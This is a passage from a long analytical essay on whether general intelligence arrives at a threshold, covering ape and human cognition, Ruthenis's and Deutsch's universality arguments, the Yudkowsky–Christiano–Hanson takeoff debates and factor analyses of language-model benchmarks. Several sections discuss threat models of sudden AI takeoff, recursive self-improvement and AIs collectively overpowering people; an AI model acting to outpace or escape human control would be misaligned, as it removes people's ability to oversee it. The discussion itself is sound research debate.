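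Tomasello explains this partly by proposing a mechanism in which young children have an evolved ability to share attention and goals with other people. MacLean (2016) reports that skills for reasoning about other minds emerge at about the same age across diverse cultures, and that at about age four, children explain behaviour by what a person believes and wants. If other apes lack something essential to these abilities, there is a threshold in mechanism, but it is in social skills, and general intelligence would be one of its later results.

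Henrich's version needs only a threshold in effects, where a small difference in how well groups copy can lead to an ever-growing difference in their technology. Suppose a group invents one technique in each generation and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. As in the geometric series described earlier, its stock of techniques levels off at 10 if it passes on 90% and at 50 if it passes on 98%. Now suppose that techniques also help people invent, so that each generation adds a further 5% of the previous generation's stock. A group that passes on 90% then keeps 95% of its stock overall and levels off at 20 techniques. A group that passes on 98% gains 3% in every generation and never levels off unless something else limits it.

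Culture may also have changed the brain. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes the idea that useful traditions favour animals that learn well, whose descendants then rely on culture even more. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested one version of this idea in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species kept in similar conditions. This fits the theory, but other differences between the two species could also explain the result.

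Some animals show parts of cumulative culture. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) had baboons reproduce patterns of squares on a touchscreen, with each baboon's answers becoming the patterns for the next. Along the chain, the baboons became more accurate and the patterns more orderly. But the apparatus passed the patterns from one baboon to the next, so the experiment doesn't show that baboons would build on one another's work without it.

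The strongest reason to doubt that culture is the whole explanation is that apes raised in human culture don't develop human-level abilities. In the late 1940s, two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Later apes learned many more signs and symbols, but none learned algebra. Something about a human child's brain must enable the child to learn from the surrounding culture. That could be a social adaptation, a larger capacity or a new kind of thought, so the cultural explanation has to be combined with at least one of these.

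### The missing species in between

These accounts are hard to choose between because humans are the only living species on the far side of the gap. Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, teaching and length of childhood, and no living species has just one or two of these differences. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, consider the matter still poorly understood.

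The gap also exists partly because the species in between died out. Lefebvre's plot of fossils from the human lineage shows brain volume increasing fairly steadily between 3.2 million and 10,000 years ago. *Homo erectus*, with a brain roughly two-thirds the size of a modern human's, made stone tools for well over a million years. If it were still alive, the difference between apes and people might look much more gradual. But fossil skulls are evidence of brain size, not ability, and ability could have changed suddenly while brains grew steadily.

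## The argument that generality is all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks general intelligence must have a threshold, whatever we learn from apes and fossils. In an online essay from 2023, Ruthenis argued from what any mind would need in order to be general, so the argument should apply to machines as well as animals. It has four premises:

1. Some capacities are either present or absent, with nothing in between. One of them is Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program.
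2. Humans have a capacity of this kind, because they can model any system that anyone can describe.
3. To make use of those models, a mind needs one planning procedure that works on every model it can build.
4. A mind without this procedure can only recombine what it already knows.

Ruthenis concludes that the threshold claim is true, and that the first AI system to cross the threshold will work so differently from earlier ones that existing safety methods won't be reliable.

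### Turing-completeness

A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. The name comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who described a machine of this kind in 1936. A basic pocket calculator is not Turing-complete, since no sequence of button presses will make it play chess or sort a list of names. A cheap laptop could run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory.

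Small improvements don't always lead from one kind of system to the other. Suppose a machine has to check whether every opening bracket in a formula has a matching closing bracket. If it can only count to ten, it will fail when the brackets are nested eleven deep. Raising the limit to twenty only moves the failure to twenty-one, whereas a machine that can always add more memory can handle any depth.

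But surprisingly simple systems can be Turing-complete. One, called Rule 110, is a row of black or white squares that update together at each step. A square will be black at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is black now, unless it and both its neighbours are black. Otherwise it will be white. With a long enough row and the right starting pattern, Rule 110 can run any program.

A critic writing as cfoster0 used such systems to argue against Ruthenis. If general intelligence resembles Turing-completeness, the threshold may be very low, and many animals and machines may have passed it long ago. It would also be the last threshold, so all later progress would come from more memory and better methods.

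Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient, because a mind also needs the planning procedure. That procedure is only useful to a mind that already has a complicated picture of the world. If a simple version worked well for everything, programmers would use it for calculators, sorting and image recognition.

That is a reasonable answer, but it means the first premise gives the conclusion little support. Ruthenis says the planning procedure is all-or-nothing because Turing-completeness is, and this doesn't follow. Every chess program runs on a computer that is Turing-complete apart from its finite memory, yet chess programs range from hopeless to superhuman.

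### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a related argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The book describes several "leaps to universality", and a review on the website Fourmilab explains some of them. An alphabet can spell any word made from its sounds, including words that nobody has spoken yet, while a script with one picture per word needs a new picture for each new word. Ten digits are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks the human mind made a similar leap and that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle explain anything.

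Deutsch (2019) applies the idea to AI in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory. He adds that technology can remove those limits.

Deutsch and Ruthenis both believe in a threshold but draw nearly opposite conclusions about risk. Ruthenis expects a system that crosses the threshold to outpace humanity soon afterwards. Deutsch thinks people have already crossed the only threshold there is, so an AGI would be a person, and dangerous in the way people are.

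### Whether people can model anything

Ruthenis supports the second premise by pointing out that people can replace a complicated system with a simpler description. A ball consists of a huge number of particles, but someone can catch it without thinking about any of them. People can also treat thousands of traders as a market, or a long series of chess moves as a strategy. Ruthenis adds that humans have yet to find anything they can't model. If minds were just collections of special skills, we might expect octopuses to regularly succeed by methods no human could understand.

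According to cfoster0, the world was at first as incomprehensible to humans as to other animals, and became comprehensible because people accumulated knowledge over many generations. This doesn't refute the premise, since no other animal has done the same. But it suggests that the ability depends partly on libraries and colleagues, not just on the individual brain. "Understand" is also a loose term here. Mathematicians say they understand 16-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, because they can do calculations about it, and some computer programs can do those calculations too.

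Finite memory is also a problem, which LeCun and his colleagues raised against Hassabis. One of Ruthenis's critics thought Turing-complete minds would differ sharply from others only if they had infinite memory and speed. The critic thought actual minds vary widely in their ability to model the world.

Deutsch accepts that these limits matter in practice. Interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, he mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With *n* cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need these times:

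| Cities | Possible routes | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 25 | 3 × 10²³ | 10 million years |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 10,000 times the age of the universe |

A universal machine can solve all four in principle. In practice it needs a better method than checking every route, and people have found methods that handle far longer lists. The problems a universal machine can actually solve therefore depend on its speed, memory and methods, which all vary by degree.

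Ruthenis replies that such limits are merely quantitative, and that pen and paper help us get around them. Pen and paper often do help, but if an idea requires someone to hold more in mind at once than they can, it may be as inaccessible to them as if they had the wrong kind of mind.

Patel presses Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that, unless they have brain damage, they could learn to do it, because they lack knowledge and culture rather than hardware. Patel objects that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that some unknown trait may lead both sets of parents to treat the twins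 alike.

Deutsch has no evidence for this trait, but his theory doesn't depend on the trait, because all humans could be universal and still differ in speed and memory for genetic reasons. The bigger difficulty is that knowing a mind is universal doesn't tell us much about what it can do if two universal minds can differ this much. AI risk depends more on what a system can do in a week than on what it could do with unlimited time.

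### One procedure for every plan

Ruthenis illustrates the third premise with noughts and crosses. Suppose you have completely forgotten the game, and someone tells you the rules and gives you an hour to think before you play a machine that moves at random. You would probably win easily. You might imagine some practice games, but first you would look at the rules and notice that the centre square is valuable. According to Ruthenis, animals can't do this, because they learn about a thing and how to use it at the same time. An animal that finds a new fruit tastes it, and learns both that the fruit exists and whether to eat it. Only a mind with a general planning procedure can form a concept first and then work out what to do with it.

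The best objection to this premise is that computer scientists combined universal computers with general planning decades ago. In the 1950s, researchers wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which tried to reach any goal by reducing the difference between the present situation and the desired one. A later design, AIXI, considers every program that could be producing what it observes and picks the action with the best expected result. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so researchers can only build approximations of it. According to cfoster0, this kind of planning has brought much smaller improvements than other changes, so the important progress probably lies in accumulating good concepts and methods.

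Ruthenis answers that general intelligence is what produces those concepts and methods efficiently, and that AIXI isn't a counterexample because it doesn't do this. But efficiency comes in degrees. If the difference between AIXI and a human is that the human finds good ideas faster, there could be any number of minds in between.

They also disagreed about whether animals lack the procedure. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to a chimpanzee, so chimpanzees never get a chance to plan from a description. cfoster0 therefore thinks language and culture are enough to explain the gap between humans and other animals. Ruthenis thinks a species can't have language without the general procedure. Either explanation could account for the gap, and neither of them had an experiment to tell the two apart.

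Patel challenges Deutsch's theory with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen anyone do it that way. The cat seems to make a guess and test it, which looks like a limited form of creativity, something Deutsch's theory does not allow. Deutsch replies that cats inherit sophisticated programs for dealing with branches and undergrowth, and that these can also work on door handles. He could be right about cats, but his theory, like the claim that only humans can draw analogies, is hard to test if every success can be explained away.

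### All-or-nothing results of gradual changes

Even if universality is all or nothing, its causes could be gradual. Another of Ruthenis's critics agreed that a mind is either universal or not, but expected the underlying properties, such as the complexity and generality of a system's rules of thumb, to improve fairly smoothly. The system would become universal when these properties reached a certain level, and little else would need to change at that moment. Similarly, *r* can pass 1 in tiny steps in the geometric series described earlier.

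Ruthenis thinks crossing the threshold matters because a universal mind can invent a concept, use it to invent another, and continue without waiting for real-world feedback to correct it. The critic agreed that this loop might be new, but saw no reason to expect it to be stronger than existing feedback loops, such as AI helping researchers build better AI.

Ruthenis replied that existing data probably contain the answers to many questions that people haven't been able to work out. AI systems that predict how proteins fold had already found better methods than people had written by hand. If other fields are similar, a mind that thinks much faster than scientists can run experiments could make a lot of progress by thought alone, though how much is hard to say. Unlike the comparison with Turing machines, this argument gives the threshold claim a mechanism.

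### A threshold that nobody notices

Ruthenis allows that an AI could become general before it became powerful. At first, the new procedure might have very little computing power, and the system's older habits might override it most of the time. Human history may be an example, since people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years.

Ruthenis gives three reasons to doubt that this delay would help researchers by letting them study a general system while it was still weak. The weak system would still work mostly in the old way, so researchers would mainly learn about the old parts. They might not recognize it as general, since it would behave much like a very advanced narrow system. And language models already have such strong habits and so much computing power that the first one to become general might be strongly superhuman almost at once. Ruthenis hopes for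 tools that can look inside a model and find the procedure directly.

These concerns are reasonable, but they make the theory much harder to test. Smoothly rising test scores would fit both a continuum and a threshold that the system had crossed unnoticed. One critic wondered how Ruthenis could be so sure that a 2022 language model, set up to pursue open-ended goals and give tasks to copies of itself, wasn't already generally intelligent.

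In reply, Ruthenis said that if a system learned a completely new board game, about as complex as chess, as well as an average human beginner, it ought to be general and to improve explosively soon afterwards. If it didn't, the theory would be wrong. But Ruthenis doubted that anyone could be confident a game was new enough, and expected to change position only after gradually improving systems had begun to invent scientific fields.

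### What Ruthenis predicted about language models

The fourth premise is easier to test because it is a claim about what minds without the procedure can't do. In 2023, Ruthenis thought language models were minds of this kind. If someone tells a model that a made-up word such as "vulpnftj" stands for −1, the model can use the word correctly in a calculation. Ruthenis suggested that it does this by filling a blank in a pattern it already has. More abstract patterns might allow it to solve equations or imitate a philosopher in the same way. On this account, a model has an enormous stock of patterns but can't make new ones outside training. Its ideas would be variations on what people had already thought, and less creative than those of an average person.

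Two years later, in *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) still expected that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. The essay describes their abilities as isolated points in the space of problems, with a little success near each one. It predicts that training them to reason at length would help mainly where answers are easy to check, and probably wouldn't lead to "math being solved". Ruthenis wrote that if it did, the other predictions might be wrong too. Deutsch likewise told The Spectator Australia that existing language models were not the way to reach AGI.

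In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had yet made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. But Anthropic's language model Claude had just made AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes.

Two much bigger results followed. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The goal is to set each variable to "true" or "false" so that every condition is met. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, a number that doubles with each extra variable. Under the hypothesis, a method could do better than doubling, but the time it took would still grow exponentially. According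 to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a method that avoids exponential growth, with no human input.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but said "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

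These results contradict the prediction that language models would produce nothing truly novel, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. They don't directly show that there is no threshold. A defender can still say that the models lack general intelligence or have crossed the threshold, but either answer means giving up part of the theory.

### How a defender can reply

One possible reply is that the models still only recombined existing ideas. In 2023, Ruthenis had already suggested that a model that has read nearly everything might connect an idea from physics with one from biology when no human expert knew both. This might look like deep insight, but the model would only be joining two existing discoveries. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the main idea may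 have been within human reach.

But by Ruthenis's own account, a model trained on everything known in 1940 could not reach the major discoveries of the next 80 years by recombination, because they required long chains of new concepts. If recombination was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, it is much more powerful than the fourth premise suggests. A mind below the threshold might then be able to transform science or do great harm.

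A defender could instead say that the 2026 models have crossed the threshold, but that gives up the prediction that language models wouldn't reach it. It is also hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's forecast in *A Bear Case* that everyone would by default die less than a year after someone found the new approach needed for AGI. Only a few weeks have passed since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence. Nobody knows when the models would have crossed the threshold. But if they crossed it some time ago, researchers have been working with general systems that were still weak enough to study, which Ruthenis considered very difficult to arrange.

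Mathematics may also be a special case, which seems the most plausible reply. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems and learn from reliable feedback. *A Bear Case* predicted the most progress in areas like this. One writer with a similar view expects AI to do well wherever there are symbols to manipulate, and would be more impressed if it came up with new mathematical concepts.

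The all-or-nothing argument also leaves little room for exceptions. In 2023, Ruthenis used mathematics as an example of a subject that no mind could master without being general, because its fields deal with such different objects. Deutsch's position leaves even less room, because he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that people find knowledge in mathematics the same way they do in other fields. But proving a famous conjecture is not the same as inventing a field, and two spectacular results don't mean that mathematics is "solved".

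Another possibility is that people supplied the general intelligence. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. One of its examples is the August result on prime numbers, which began when an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis.

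Deutsch considers choosing the problem especially important. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he accepted a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Deutsch would be convinced if a future model solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. The 2026 results don't meet this test because people chose the problems.

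But choosing the Riemann hypothesis took no special insight, because it was already the most famous open problem in mathematics. Many doctoral students also work on problems their supervisors chose, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Alpöge's guidance is a better reason for caution about the Riemann proof, though that reason doesn't apply to the core algorithm for 3-SAT.

Finally, a defender might argue, as Collas (2026) does in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems and proofs are only a residue. Just reading 17 million lines, at two seconds a line for eight hours a day, would take more than three years. A later version of the Riemann proof has 76,000 lines, which would take a little over five days to read. The shorter version gives some support to Ruthenis's claim that people can get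 around the limits of their memory by finding simpler descriptions.

If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, a threshold in understanding is a poor guide to what AI can do, and so to how dangerous it could be. Collas may still be right about what mathematicians should value.

These results weaken the fourth premise most. Someone can still believe in a threshold by placing it lower or defining novelty more strictly, but should then say in advance what systems below it can't do. In 2023, one of Ruthenis's critics suggested a suitable test, which was to remove a whole scientific field from a model's training data and see whether the model could reinvent it from the problems that inspired it. The critic's example was complexity theory, the field that includes the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

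## Whether human evolution predicts a jump in AI

Even if generality comes in degrees, AI could still gain a lot of it very suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that something similar happened in human evolution. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have very similar designs.
2. Humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees in a few million years, which is a short time for evolution.
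3. So a small change to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.
4. Developers often make changes to AI that are at least as large.
5. So AI may suddenly become much more powerful, perhaps with little warning.

In a recent version of this argument, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as a slightly upgraded chimpanzee brain, three or four times larger, with no extra "engineering" module to explain the moon landings. AI models can grow much faster than brains did. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and GPT-4, released four years later, has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate.

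The first premise is mostly right, though "small" is relative. According to Schoenemann, brain volume roughly tripled over about three million years of human evolution, even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy and larger brains take longer to mature. That growth took over 100,000 generations. But a comparison in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* helps Yudkowsky's case. The number of neurons also roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with much less dramatic results than in human evolution.

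The second premise leaves out the long delay between modern brains and modern technology. Changes in the brain let people accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge gave them most of their power. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) concludes that the gap in technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", because it depends on language and cumulative innovation, and a species can go from having no language to having one only once.

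Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since models had some of both from the start. They suggest that something else, such as long-term memory, could be a threshold, and that an AI might improve sharply once it had the last missing piece. They also say that nobody knows which change mattered in humans or can tell how close AI is to an equivalent change. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes human evolution hard to use as a forecast for AI.

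If the analogy with human evolution holds, there should be an AI system like a chimpanzee, with nearly all the machinery of general intelligence but almost none of its power. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was less deeply general than a chimpanzee, though it could handle a wide variety of text problems. Its successors are even harder to compare with a chimpanzee because they can write software.

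### Selecting for usefulness

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, made an influential objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Chimpanzees are bad at technology, science and building on each other's knowledge, but natural selection hardly favored these skills in their ancestors. Simple changes that would have made them much better may have gone unused for millions of years. Such skills could improve quickly once they began to help our own ancestors survive and reproduce.

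Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have waited so long. Christiano thinks AI developers will always care about usefulness, so they will make the easy improvements early, and usefulness will grow fairly smoothly.

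Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. He calls this a slow takeoff, though it would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

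Christiano thinks an AI with a chimpanzee's computing power would be more useful than a chimpanzee, because developers would train it to do useful work. He expects it to be a cheap and rather dim assistant, with a decent fraction of the value of a human-level system.

In an online debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved separate abilities for each. Humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and the same brains turned out to be good enough for all three sciences. So at least one design gives ability in many domains at once, and AI developers might find another. Yudkowsky added that a forerunner with 95% of the ideas often has far less than 10% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency that existed a year before Bitcoin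 came close to it.

Yudkowsky is right that a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't show that AI will improve smoothly. Christiano has removed one reason to expect a jump, but he still needs a reason to expect steady progress. He argues that technologies usually improve steadily when many people are already spending heavily on them.

But Yudkowsky also conceded that generality should develop somewhat differently when developers aim for it, and that AI may well become universal while still weaker than a human. He expected developers to then give such a system a hundred times more computing power, and thought it might already have skills that early humans lacked, such as programming. That worry is reasonable, but it no longer rests on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, because evolution never made a brain a hundred times larger in a year.

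*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a different objection. Evolution works in small steps, so if intelligence rose abruptly, some small steps must produce large gains. A developer looking for the steepest improvements in intelligence should find these steps more often than evolution did. The paper also objects that developers don't select for intelligence directly, only for things they can measure. The first point may support Christiano's view, because if developers find the steep steps early, the systems that take them will be small and weak.

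### What developers could overlook

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo gives a 50% chance of being true. The second is that developers will continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much more powerful, which he gives a 30% chance.

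If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was unsure these were the right questions.

The first claim depends on why other animals lack advanced culture. Ngo considers three explanations:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that it is the main reason |
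|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without other human-level abilities | 40% |
| It would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% |
| It is too complex to evolve without those abilities | 15% |

The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Language is useless to the first animal that has it, because that animal has nobody to talk to. Listeners also have to worry about lies. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often by starting with relatives.

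The first explanation would make a jump more likely. As in the earlier example of groups that pass on their techniques, slightly more accurate copying can make culture much more valuable, so a small gain in memory or attention could have a large effect. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of skills a group can pass on might still grow gradually.

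Ngo's doubts about the second claim seem stronger. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a training process rather than design a model's abilities in detail. They don't fully understand the network it produces, and they can train only for what they know how to score. If they overlook an important idea while computing power keeps growing, they may get a much bigger jump when they find it.

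This suggests a more plausible AI counterpart to the chimpanzee, a model that is excellent at everything its developers can score but lacks some ability they can't score or haven't thought of. Learning from experience on the job is one candidate. Unlike a chimpanzee, such a model would still be useful, because people could fill in for what it lacked. Ngo gives this as a reason to expect the economic value of AI to grow fairly smoothly even if developers overlook big ideas. The same reasoning should worry people who take comfort from smooth growth, because fixing a model's last important weakness might suddenly let it do without people, even if revenue from AI had been rising steadily for years.

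### Knowledge that dies with its owner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks the analogy fails because of how knowledge passes between generations. Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that knowledge is lost when they die. They pass on little besides their genes, which change very slowly. Humans preserve more of what they learn by teaching their children.

Pope illustrates the size of the effect with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second. In a 20-year generation, it makes

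2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The calculation treats a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool as equal units, which they aren't, but the difference is so large that the conclusion probably survives.

AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, then keep what it has learned and copy it perfectly. They don't train billions of models for a lifetime each, delete them all, then slightly adjust the design. Pope concludes that AI developers have already made the change that caused the human jump, so they can't get the same jump again.

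Pope emphasizes that a chimpanzee learns a great deal but passes on very little. The closest AI counterpart may be a chatbot that works something out in one conversation and has forgotten it by the next. Models have so far learned far less in conversations than in training, so keeping it all would not bring anything like a 100,000-fold gain. The gain could become much larger if millions of AI agents spend months on difficult work and developers find a good way to combine what they learn.

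Pope's argument is the most convincing of the three against the analogy because he identifies a mechanism and shows that AI development mostly lacks it. The argument doesn't fully explain why humans escaped the bottleneck when chimpanzees, which also learn from each other, did not. If a small change in the brain was responsible, Yudkowsky's third premise is still true. But that change would be one that made culture possible, and AI systems already start with human culture in their training data.

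Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI might speed up AI research or seek out new data that makes it more capable. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to prepare for, because researchers can experiment with early versions. Christiano similarly expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky responds by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases an average of 0.999 others but grows exponentially at 1.001, much like the geometric series described earlier when *r* passes 1. By this analogy, the mediocre stage would exist but could be very short. Its length depends on how much AI speeds up research, which developers can measure but can't infer from fossils.

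### A few insights or a great deal of content

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what intelligence consists of in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough for a small team to build an AI that quickly improved itself and overtook everyone. Hanson thought powerful tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community.

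Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor comparison because a mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it.

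Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which a sceptic says that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, and so should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other speaker replies that "a single missing gear" might make the difference between walking and flying. Hanson answered that chimpanzees fell behind partly because a useful gene can't easily cross from one species to another, whereas people can copy each other's inventions, which limits how far ahead an inventor gets. In his analogy, the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be a developer that couldn't copy the leader. Yudkowsky replied that AIs might share improvements, but humans could not install them in their own brains. That seems right, and it means that competition between developers could prevent one AI from dominating the others and still not protect people from AIs as a group.

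Hanson still holds this general view. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general, and that several modest changes to the brain made human language and culture possible.

### What language models support

Language models count against Hanson's idea of where the content would come from. He admired Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected AI to be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. Instead, models learned from ordinary writing, and a fairly simple design, the transformer, worked for languages, programming and images without separate hand-built tools for each. This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

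But Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. The same design learns little without huge amounts of text and computing power, both of which Yudkowsky underrated. No small team with a secret insight has left everyone else behind, either. Several companies have built models of similar ability, partly by adopting each other's methods. The most important insight was a way to absorb content automatically, so the two sides were less opposed than they seemed in 2008.

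Events since 2021 have fit Christiano's general picture fairly well, but his numbers less well. Coding assistants went from barely useful to very useful over many versions, as he expected. In the 2021 debate, he guessed that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, would start by earning less than $10 million a year and then double its earnings annually, which would have brought them to at most about $160 million in 2025. Anthropic says its coding tool Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025. Christiano also expected competitors to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has remained dominant and extremely profitable.

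Yudkowsky made fewer testable predictions. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two, so neither outcome could have counted for or against him. He was more definite about investment. Christiano imagined trillions of dollars of investment in AI before any takeoff, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. Technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, so investment has moved towards the level Christiano imagined but hasn't yet reached it.

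This record doesn't rule out a jump from a different kind of AI. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a new approach that could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Such a system would be a true AI chimpanzee, since it would look useless until shortly before it became extremely powerful. Language models have not followed this path, because people found them useful long before they could rival experts. A new approach still could, but the main evidence would have to come from how it works, because the human case has too many special causes to settle the question.

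## Whether abilities in AI models rise together and whether they arrive suddenly

Language models can provide evidence that fossils can't, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same tests. If one mechanism produced all of a model's abilities, scores on very different tests should rise together. If that mechanism had a threshold, scores might also rise suddenly. Both patterns seem to occur, but both have more ordinary explanations.

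### A very large general factor

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They interpreted it as general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of an ability to solve new kinds of problems.

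In later analyses, a single factor accounted for even more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, from jokes to scientific ideas, and grouped the scores into six domains. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance.

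These shares are well above the 40–60% typical of human tests. Part of the difference may be because Beaty and colleagues averaged about 11 sets of tasks in each domain, which removes much of the random error. But on five tasks that both people and models did, creativity was still more general in the models.

A large general factor can coexist with very uneven abilities in individual models because, as with Spearman's schoolboys, correlations can't reveal strengths and weaknesses that the whole group shares.

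Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by adapting three psychological tests for ten models. In one, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text. Scores on a picture-puzzle test barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the general factor covers fewer abilities than its size suggests.

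### Size, data and release dates

A factor that accounts for 75% of the variance has an average loading of about 0.87, since 0.87² is 0.75. So anything that correlates at 0.87 with every benchmark could produce the factor by itself. It could be the developer's budget, for example, rather than a reasoning mechanism inside the models, because more money can buy more chips, cleaner data and more staff, which tend to help with every subject.

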